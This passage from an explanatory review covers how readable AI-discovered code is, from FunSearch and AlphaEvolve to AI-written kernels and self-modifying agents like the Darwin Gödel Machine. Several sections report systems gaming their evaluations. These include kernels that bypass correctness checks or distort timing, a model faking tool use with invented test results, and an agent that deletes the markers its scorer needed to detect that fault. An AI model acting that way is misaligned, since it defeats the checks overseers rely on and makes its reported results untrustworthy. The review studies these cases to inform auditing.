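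An agent under this rule outputs its choice of action and some extra predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes these outputs and the rewards and determines what the agent is trained to minimise. At first the meta-network's weights are random and the rule is useless. Many agents then train with it, each in its own environment. The system calculates which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, makes that change and repeats the process.

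*GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, puts the training of the first version, Disco57, at about 34.2 billion steps across 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. They tested Disco57 on two collections of environments it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games that neither had been trained on. Larger and more varied sets of training environments led to better rules, which also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

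Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions pick out features of coming events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices will be. This finding identifies some of the information available to the rule, but it does not explain how the meta-network uses that information to change the agent.

Google DeepMind has released the code and weights of Disco103, but researchers mostly have to run the rule to find out how it behaves in a new situation. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests it on agents that must cooperate with a partner that is also learning. A year after the rule was published, researchers still did not know whether a rule discovered with single agents would work in that setting.

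### Turning a network into a formula

People can sometimes replace a learned network with a formula after the search. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) started from PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that discourages large changes to an agent's behaviour in a single update. The researchers replaced the part that does this with a neural network and evolved its weights. They then studied what the network had learned and wrote a formula based on it. Both the network and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results in simulated physical tasks, so using the readable version did not obviously reduce performance.

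This network's output depended on only two quantities: how much more or less likely an action had become, and how much better or worse than expected the action had turned out. A person can therefore plot the output on a single graph. The underlying theory also required the output never to be negative, and to be zero when the agent's behaviour had not changed.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tried to automate the translation. They fed artificial inputs to a learned network, recorded its outputs and used an evolutionary search to find a formula that reproduced them. They concluded that formulas do not scale well to rules with many inputs or to recurrent rules, which carry information from one step to the next. One optimiser they studied has 12 inputs. Disco103 is recurrent, so it would probably be difficult to translate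 this way.

The search software in these experiments could pick a formula by balancing accuracy against complexity, but Goldie and colleagues used the most accurate formula regardless of its complexity, because it consistently gave better results.

Researchers have also had a language model write learning rules directly as code. This approach usually needs to test tens of candidates, compared with thousands for an evolutionary search over formulas, and it worked well as long as it had a good existing algorithm to start from. Because the rules are already code, nobody has to translate them.

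The choice of form also limits what a search can find. Real and colleagues note that their programs could not represent convolutions, a standard component of image recognition. Chen and colleagues argue that learned networks, which train on small tasks, struggle on much larger ones. DiscoRL weakens that argument, since it transferred to new games and larger agents. But no search over readable rules appears to have had experience comparable to DiscoRL's 34 billion steps, so it is unknown how much of DiscoRL's performance depends on its being a network.

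## AI-written schedulers and kernels inside AI infrastructure

Every large language model depends on schedulers and kernels, which its users never see. A scheduler decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. A kernel is a small, heavily optimised program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or similar chip. Because these programs run constantly, even a 1% saving is valuable, and language models now write some of them. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes writing fast kernels as a concrete bottleneck in AI development. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that the models it serves to users were helping to improve the infrastructure for future models.

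This code varies widely in legibility. Google's data centres use an AI-written scheduling rule that is seven lines long. Some kernels for OpenAI's own chip run to about 3,000 lines, and by one account the engineers who showed one to visitors could not explain it.

### The loop behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an evaluator. The user writes the evaluator, which scores candidates, and a skeleton program with one short function left open to change. Each round has four steps:

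1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scorers.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of an empty third version.
3. The language model writes the third version.
4. The evaluator runs it, discards it if it fails or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.

FunSearch's published results took about a million samples from the model. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each with a top program from a surviving one.

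FunSearch also mildly favours simpler programs. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, chooses a group by score, and then favours the shorter programs in that group. Length only affects the choice between programs that score the same, so it cannot favour a bad program over a better one, as the usual size penalty in genetic programming can.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, applies the loop to larger pieces of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples. The engineer marks the blocks of code that may change, and the model proposes edits to them. A second language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and the system can add this grade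 to the score. AlphaEvolve can also track program length and complexity, but *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that this helps keep the candidates varied, which is different from making them short.

### What people learned by reading a discovered program

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, where no three points lie on a line. The capacity measures how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions increases. FunSearch found a 12-dimensional building block for large cap sets that raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

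The researchers then read the program. It treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, so they checked the building block and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They told FunSearch to look only for building blocks with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle up to 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The pattern would have been much harder to spot in the original building block's list of 792 vectors.

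Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said of these programs, "When I study them, I learn something" (Google DeepMind, 2023). Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the programs' readability to the preference for short programs and to the language model's training on human code, which traditional genetic programming lacks. But they claim only that the programs are easier to read than a list of numbers, which is a low standard. They also simplified one program by hand before they could describe its cap set explicitly, and wrote the comments in another program themselves.

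The commented program was a rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible. Suppose an item of size 3 arrives when one bin has 4 units of space left and another has 8. The usual rule, best fit, puts the item in the bin with 4 units left, leaving a gap of 1 unit that may never be filled. Several of the discovered rules use the fullest suitable bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to leave more room. On one simulated set of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

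### A seven-line rule in Google's data centres

Scheduling jobs is a kind of bin packing with two sizes, because each job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded. Borg, Google's scheduler, finds the machines that can run a job and then uses a scoring rule to help choose among them. AlphaEvolve found this one:

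$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job, other objectives aside. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, the rule gives these scores:

| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
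|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The sum of the two fractions is smallest, at 2, when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so it penalises the second machine, where the job would use up processors much faster than memory. The first two terms favour emptier machines, so the third machine wins.

The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, which misleadingly suggests the capacity left over after the job is placed. A reader who trusted those names would conclude that the first two terms favour a tight fit, when they do the opposite. The code is only seven lines long, so checking the definitions takes a few seconds. The reader may also notice that the rule would divide by zero for a job that needed no processor time or no memory, though the surrounding software presumably excludes such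 jobs.

The formula does not, however, show why weighting its four terms equally works so well, or whether equal weights would still suit a different mix of jobs. Google's evidence that the formula works is empirical. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that used past records from the data centres, tested the winner on more recent records, and then deployed it across all the data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

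Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the scheduling policy. Novikov and colleagues preferred the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they consider essential in a system this important. They give no scores for the learned policy, so we don't know how much better the code performed, but in this case there was apparently no "legibility tax" of the kind that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

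The scheduler also has a safeguard that does not depend on anyone reading the rule. Borg checks that every machine on the list can run the job before the rule scores them, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that is too small.

### Gemini's training kernel and Google's chips

AlphaEvolve's work on a kernel for training Gemini, Google's main family of language models, had similar protection. A chip multiplies large matrices in smaller blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve could change the rule that chooses the tile size but not the multiplication itself. It timed each candidate rule on real chips, using half of a set of matrix shapes collected from actual use, and the researchers tested the final rule on the other half.

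The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time. The work took days instead of months. Gemini models wrote the edits, so an AI system directly improved the process that produces its successors.

In another task, AlphaEvolve had more freedom. It edited the compiler's internal version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another. Engineers normally look at this form of the code only for debugging. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster in the configuration Google tested. During the search, AlphaEvolve compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, so people had to study the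 code in this case.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each unit of data in a request. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. The announcement does not describe how engineers checked this circuit or whether they can now explain it. An earlier AlphaEvolve circuit was easy to explain because the change removed unnecessary bits, and Google's chip designers checked it in Verilog, the hardware language they already used.

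### The kernel that OpenAI's engineers could not explain

In a 2026 interview with Mansour Karam of *Fireside Alpha*, Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, described watching OpenAI engineers scroll through a kernel that AI had written to run a DeepSeek model. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him at length. Nanos thought the engineers knew a great deal about the hardware and the system's concepts but had no idea what the kernel did. "You can go line by line and it's like nope, nope, nope," he said. This did not worry him, because the AI tested its own kernels and they were correct and fast. He thought people do not necessarily have to reason deeply about code at this level.

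This observation is second-hand, because Nanos gave his impression of what other people understood, and the engineers do not appear to have commented publicly. Tangermann also probably overstates the kernel's importance by describing it as the core of OpenAI's efforts to use its hardware well. The kernel ran another company's model, and OpenAI seems to have needed it only for a benchmark.

That detail comes from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own report on what appears to be the same visit. The report describes tests of Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for running language models. OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's type of attention until it ran the benchmark. Its coding system, Codex, then wrote one without help from the kernel engineers. The report describes the chip's kernels as similar to assembly code, and mentions correctness checks and a custom sanitizer,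 which watches a running program for certain kinds of error. It does not mention anyone being unable to explain the code.

OpenAI's own account, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), does not address the question either. It calls the chip a "clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI". Engineers describe the work, including where data is stored and how the parts communicate, and AI then optimises how the chip carries it out. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

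Shan and colleagues are less sure that the chip is predictable. Its cores depend on fetching data from memory before they need it, which makes their timing harder to reason about, and the researchers expect Codex to work out most of those details. The two descriptions may be compatible, because an engineer could understand the description of the work without being able to explain the 3,000 lines of code that carry it out.

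The anecdote also doesn't show whether the engineers could have explained the kernel after a week's work. If Codex wrote it alone, they may have had no reason to study it before showing it to visitors. Oertel and colleagues found that even tiny programs take longer to check when they are unfamiliar. The kernel was still not legible to the engineers in the time they had, which matters if OpenAI's practice is to use such kernels without that week of study.

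### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to turn ordinary neural-network code into kernels for Nvidia graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard neural-network library.

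Outsiders could check this claim because Sakana had published the kernels. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that, over the next few days, one user on X measured a threefold slowdown and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that the code was subtly wrong. Another reader, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the search had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

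Sakana confirmed the flaw. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked @main_horse, apologised, and said it had since closed many such loopholes.

A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found further problems. The researchers ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some of the tasks had correct answers so close to zero that rounding errors could dominate them. If a test accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct answer is smaller than that, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, METR had found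 many of these faulty tasks, and its quality filters removed 43 of them.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning distorted the timing, producing an apparent 18-fold speed-up with no real improvement. According to the paper, people often have to inspect code carefully to detect such tricks.

### Does a kernel with a clear specification need a reader?

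There is a good argument for Nanos's view. It is easy to say what a kernel should compute, and there is usually already a slower program that people trust. Engineers can check the fast kernel without reading it by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. *The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA* (tgmerritt) describes a developer who made a similar choice. He could not explain his AI-written kernel, but he submitted it to FlashInfer, a widely used open-source library, after it passed all six correctness tests.

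The comparison is hard because two correct kernels rarely give exactly the same numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A fast kernel often changes the order of additions, so the test has to allow some error, and a kernel that takes shortcuts can pass if its error stays within that limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of the kernels submitted by AI agents for gaming the test. The most common method, found in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate with less precision than the task required.

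Even the specification is often incomplete. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) lists four kernels that all fit the description "FP8 attention kernel", meaning one that calculates attention with 8-bit numbers. They use different precision in their intermediate steps, so their results can differ by about 1%. He proposes a written contract for each kernel that states the permitted inputs, the allowed error and the program that defines the right answer. Each contract would also need a deliberately bad kernel that passes ordinary tests, to show that the contract's own test can catch it.

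Testing the whole model may not reveal a small error either. Shan and colleagues confirmed that models on Jalapeño scored about as well on school mathematics problems as they did on Nvidia chips. This comparison would catch a badly broken kernel, but scores also vary for harmless reasons. Veit cites an experiment in which one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by about 9% when researchers changed only the type and number of graphics processors and how many questions they ran at once.

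Kernels can also fail on inputs that were never tested. DeepMind could test AlphaDev's sorting routines on every possible order of their inputs, but two 4 by 4 matrices of 8-bit numbers have 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, too many to test. Random samples can miss whole categories of input, such as an unusual matrix size that the kernel accepts but handles wrongly. KernelBench originally tested each task with a single input configuration. Turing, an AI company, reports that when Meta added hidden inputs and a stronger baseline, the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, meaning its kernels were slower than the baseline.

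The hardware can change too. Veit describes a test in which researchers ran 87,840 small models on chips from five manufacturers. Outputs disagreed with those from an Nvidia chip in 0.2% of cases on AMD's chip and 14.1% on Apple's. People wrote most of this software, so the problem is not unique to AI. But a search that times kernels on one chip does not penalize them for depending on that chip, as Thompson's evolved circuit did. The compiler can also introduce errors. In 2026 a writer at SemiAnalysis had a language model look for faults in Nvidia's and AMD's compilers overnight, and it quickly found many. A person could therefore read a kernel, correctly conclude that it was right, and still get wrong answers when it ran.

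For this reason, careful reading cannot replace tests on the actual chip. But reading can catch problems that tests miss. Comparing outputs is reliable only if the kernel cannot interfere with the comparison, and in Sakana's case it could. Running the kernel separately from the code that evaluates it reduces this risk. *SOL-ExecBench* also used a language model to inspect the submitted code, so the reader need not always be a person. The AI checkers that Lange and colleagues built judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, in small sets where guessing would score about 50%.

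The argument from a clear specification holds best when the AI-written code cannot give a wrong answer. For example, Google's scheduling rule only ranks machines that can do the job, and its tiling rule only chooses how to divide up a multiplication that other code performs. The argument also holds when engineers can test every input or have a proof that covers them all. In these cases, engineers can use the code safely without understanding it, although they may still want to understand it if it slows down on a new chip. Even then, understanding it may matter less if an AI system can write a replacement in a few days, but the replacement will only be as reliable as the tests it has to pass.

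People therefore have to understand the evaluator, even if they never read the kernel. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the evaluator's scoring before the system reliably moved towards valid solutions.

A kernel also deserves more checking if it is used in training, because a fault there can pass into the model's weights. Jalapeño runs models that have already finished training, so if one of its kernels has a fault, OpenAI can replace the kernel and later answers will be right.

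## Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-modifying agent edits the software that runs it, unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits programs that people want to use for other purposes. The edited version makes the next edit, so each version is a successor system of the one before. In most current systems the agent changes only its scaffold, which is ordinary source code and written instructions, so people can read every change. It is harder to establish whether they can still understand the agent after dozens of changes.

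### Change only after a proof

The theory is much older than the practice. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The program starts with one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. Its designer also supplies axioms, which are statements that the proofs can take for granted. They describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. A typical utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

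$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$ and $E$ stands for the expected value.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that making the change now gives a higher utility than leaving the code alone, which includes the option of continuing to search. If one rewrite would add 5 to the utility, but the machine could expect to gain 7 by searching a little longer for a better one, it could not prove that the first rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

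Anyone could check such a proof mechanically, because each step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The new code might still be hard to read, just as `leap_fast` is hard to read despite Hüffner's proof. The proof also depends on the axioms, so if the utility function leaves out something people care about, a harmful rewrite could have a valid proof.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either, but engineers routinely adopt useful changes without proof.

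### From a proof to a benchmark score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of self-modification but tested changes instead of requiring proof that they would help. They consider such proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful for a coding agent, but one designed for a particular setup may confuse the agent in another.

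Replacing the proof with a benchmark makes the machine practical but removes the guarantee. A proof covers every situation that the axioms describe, while a benchmark covers only a sample of tasks, so chance affects the score. An agent that can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind will score below 43% or above 57% on about one in four random samples of 60 tasks. The score also doesn't measure how good the agent's later versions will be, which the Gödel machine's proof had to take into account.

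In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO generated, altered and tested its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The later Darwin Gödel Machine can keep a change without anyone reading it first.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

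The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed. It writes a description of one general improvement, as if reporting an issue to a software project.
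3. The parent implements the improvement in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates on the harder benchmark attempt 200 in all.
5. The system stores the new agent in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, only 51.3% of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code.

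The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ such children, its weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. One with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. The formula does not include the size or clarity of the code.

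The underlying language model stayed fixed throughout. On SWE-bench, it was the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents also could not edit the code that manages the archive and selects parents. Everything that changed was therefore text that a person could read, but a safety rule that applies only when a company retrains its model would not cover any of these changes. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) therefore argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that audits should track changes to the scaffold too.

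### What self-modification and the archive added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, up from 20%. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one component changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
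| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Much of the improvement did not depend on agents becoming better at editing. When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad edit became the starting point for all later edits.

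The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, so the exact differences between versions are uncertain. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. An overseer who reads the agent's history therefore cannot assume that every edit was an improvement at the time.

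### Edits that a person can follow

Zhang and colleagues published the edits behind their best agents as diffs, which show the lines each edit added and removed. Several are easy to explain. One lets the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. A later edit removes the command for overwriting an existing file, along with its description, and adds a command that changes a particular piece of text only if that text occurs exactly once. This condition prevents the agent from changing the wrong copy.

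Another edit checks whether the agent's proposed fix is empty or alters only test files. If so, the agent starts again from the original code, for up to three attempts in total. The purpose is obvious from the names and comments, and the agent also wrote tests for the check.

This edit also contains a mistake. The check treats a file as a test only if its full path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. Astropy, an astronomy library in the benchmark, keeps many tests in folders such as `astropy/modeling/tests/`. If the agent changed only `test_separable.py` in that folder, the check would count the file as source code and accept the fix. The agent's own tests do not cover this case.

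The same function, written by a language model, contains an intron, a condition that never has any effect. The condition is supposed to skip deleted files, which a diff marks with the path `/dev/null`. But an earlier line collects only paths that begin with `b/`, so `/dev/null` never reaches the condition. A comment in the code gives a plausible purpose for it.

### A perfect score without a solution

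The history of an agent's edits is most useful when the agent's score is misleading. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out fake tool use, including invented test results, without running anything. Their scoring program detected this using special markers in the agent's records.

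One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits without solving it. The edit that produced this agent removed the markers that the scoring program needed to detect the fault, which the instructions had forbidden. The agents could not see the detection code in this case, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they could.

The archive links each agent to its parent and to the edit that created it, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a specific change in the code. Thompson and Layzell had similarly used saved ancestors to find the first circuit that responded to frequency. The changes to those evolved circuits had no intention behind them, whereas each step in the Darwin Gödel Machine also has a written proposal and a log of test results, which makes its records more informative.

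But the edit that removed the markers looks harmless by itself. Its comments describe a change to a more structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. A reader can use the lineage record to find the edit, but to see what is wrong with it, they also have to know how the scoring program uses the markers, and the edit doesn't include that code.

Such cases occur in more than one experiment. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined real runs of several self-improving agents and consistently found edits that produced illusory gains or broke rules the agents were meant to follow. These edits often persisted in the ancestry of the best agent, so a high final score does not justify skipping a review of the agent's edit history.

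### Judging an agent by its descendants

Selecting parents by their scores assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that this is not always true. It instead estimates an agent's potential from the combined results of its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves four of ten tasks and its descendants solve 18 of 30, while agent B solves five of ten and its descendants solve nine of 30. B has the better score, but A's branch has solved 22 of 40 tasks and B's only 14, so the system is more likely to continue from A. This way of choosing takes some account of later rewrites, as the Gödel machine does, but it uses evidence from the past instead of a proof about the future. It also means that a person who wants to know why the search pursued a particular agent has to look at the whole branch.

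*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits its code. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also provide another agent's attempt at the same task, or attempts at several tasks, to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B held fixed, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

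An agent in this system works out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own code instead of copying the other agent's code. The archive then stores the new agent as a child of the one that was edited, so a family tree alone does not show where the idea came from. To trace the idea, an overseer would also need the record of the attempts that prompted the edit.

### Editing the improvement procedure

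In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that diagnoses failures and proposes improvements, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code for doing tasks and the code for making edits, and it may rewrite either.

The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. Then they moved the improved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the editing code. After 50 rounds, the best agents had improved their test score by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement was 0.62 when the researchers moved only the editing code, 0.10 when they moved only the task code, and zero when they moved neither. So the hyperagents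 had learned something general about making improvements. However, part of the gain came from giving answers in the required format, which the starting agents had scored zero for failing to do.

Some of what they learned is easy to read. One hyperagent wrote a class that records the score of each generation and compares the average of the last five with that of the previous five. Another feature is a memory of conclusions in plain English. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later generation should combine the two. A person can check these statements against the logs.

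The notes a hyperagent keeps in memory make its past decisions easier to understand, but they also influence later ones. A reader predicting the next edit to a Darwin Gödel Machine agent can start from a fixed procedure, but for a hyperagent they have to know its current editing code and memory, both of which may have changed since the last round.

The main experiments still kept parent selection and evaluation fixed, partly for safety, but Zhang and colleagues also report early attempts to make parent selection editable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer supplies part of the evaluation and evolves together with the coding agent. If a score rises in such a system, an overseer must determine whether the agent improved or the reviewer's standards changed.

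### Do readable edits make a readable system?

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that self-modification could produce increasingly complex and uninterpretable logic, and the hyperagents paper warns that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. There is little data to test these predictions.

The published diffs allow a small measurement, because they contain line numbers. They give these file sizes for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agents:

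| File and edit | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|
| Main program: check the fix and retry | 203 | 276 |
| Editing tool: view a range of lines | 155 | 212 |
| Editing tool: replace a piece of text | 212 | 242 |

One edit lengthened the main program by 36%, and two edits lengthened the editing tool by 56%. Each edit added a working feature, so the growth is not necessarily bloat, and a programmer could still read both files in an afternoon. But an agent that kept growing at this rate would soon be large.

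*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) plots the number of lines of Python in a scaffold, also called a harness, after every iteration of a run with GPT-5.6 Sol, together with the main changes. The plot's vertical axis has a break between the starting version and the first iteration, which suggests a large jump in size at the first step. A count of Python lines can miss growth elsewhere, for example in an agent's memory.

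*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists harness bloat among the field's open problems, but nobody appears to have published measurements of duplicated or leftover code over the generations of a self-modifying agent. No study seems to have tested whether an evolved scaffold is harder for engineers to explain, predict or change safely than the starting version.

Leftover code would be expensive to find by testing. Running one Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so removing ten edits one at a time and testing each version would cost about $3,500, and the scores would still be too noisy to show whether an edit worth two or three points mattered. Algebra and automatic analysis have removed dead code from evolved formulas and learning algorithms. These methods can find a condition that can never be met, like the one for deleted files, but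 they cannot determine whether a paragraph of instructions still affects a language model.

The final agent is also likely to be harder to understand than the individual edits that produced it. A diff shows what changed relative to the parent, but a reader of the final agent has to know how all the surviving edits work together. Ten edits form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. Most pairs will not affect each other, but someone has to establish which ones do. For example, one edit might make the agent retry a failed fix three times, and a later one might make it produce three candidate fixes and choose the best. Each edit is simple, but if every retry produces three new candidates, the agent could generate nine fixes for one task.

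### Keeping the changes small

Some newer systems limit what each edit can do. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts only bounded edits that pass regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work, and reports that the accepted changes were small and auditable. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) restricts each repair to the functions involved in a failure and a few new helper functions. This puts simplicity pressure on each edit but not on the whole program, so 50 repairs that each added two helpers would add 100 in total.

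A developer could also edit one version at a time instead of keeping an archive. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), this makes a system easier to audit, but the search often gets stuck. The loss in performance can be large, judging by the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose score rose only from 20% to 23% without an archive. Alternatively, the developer could keep the archive during the search and have someone simplify the best agent afterwards, as people did with Lion. The developer would then have to test the simplified agent, because a shorter scaffold may work less well with the same model.

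Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-modifying agent could also make itself more transparent, if transparency were part of its score. Transparency would be hard to measure, though. A limit on length could reward code like `leap_fast`, and a language model's judgement of clarity might not match a person's. An edit can also defeat a measurement without improving what it was meant to measure, as happened when the agent removed the markers.

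## Modular structure in evolved networks, language models and codebases

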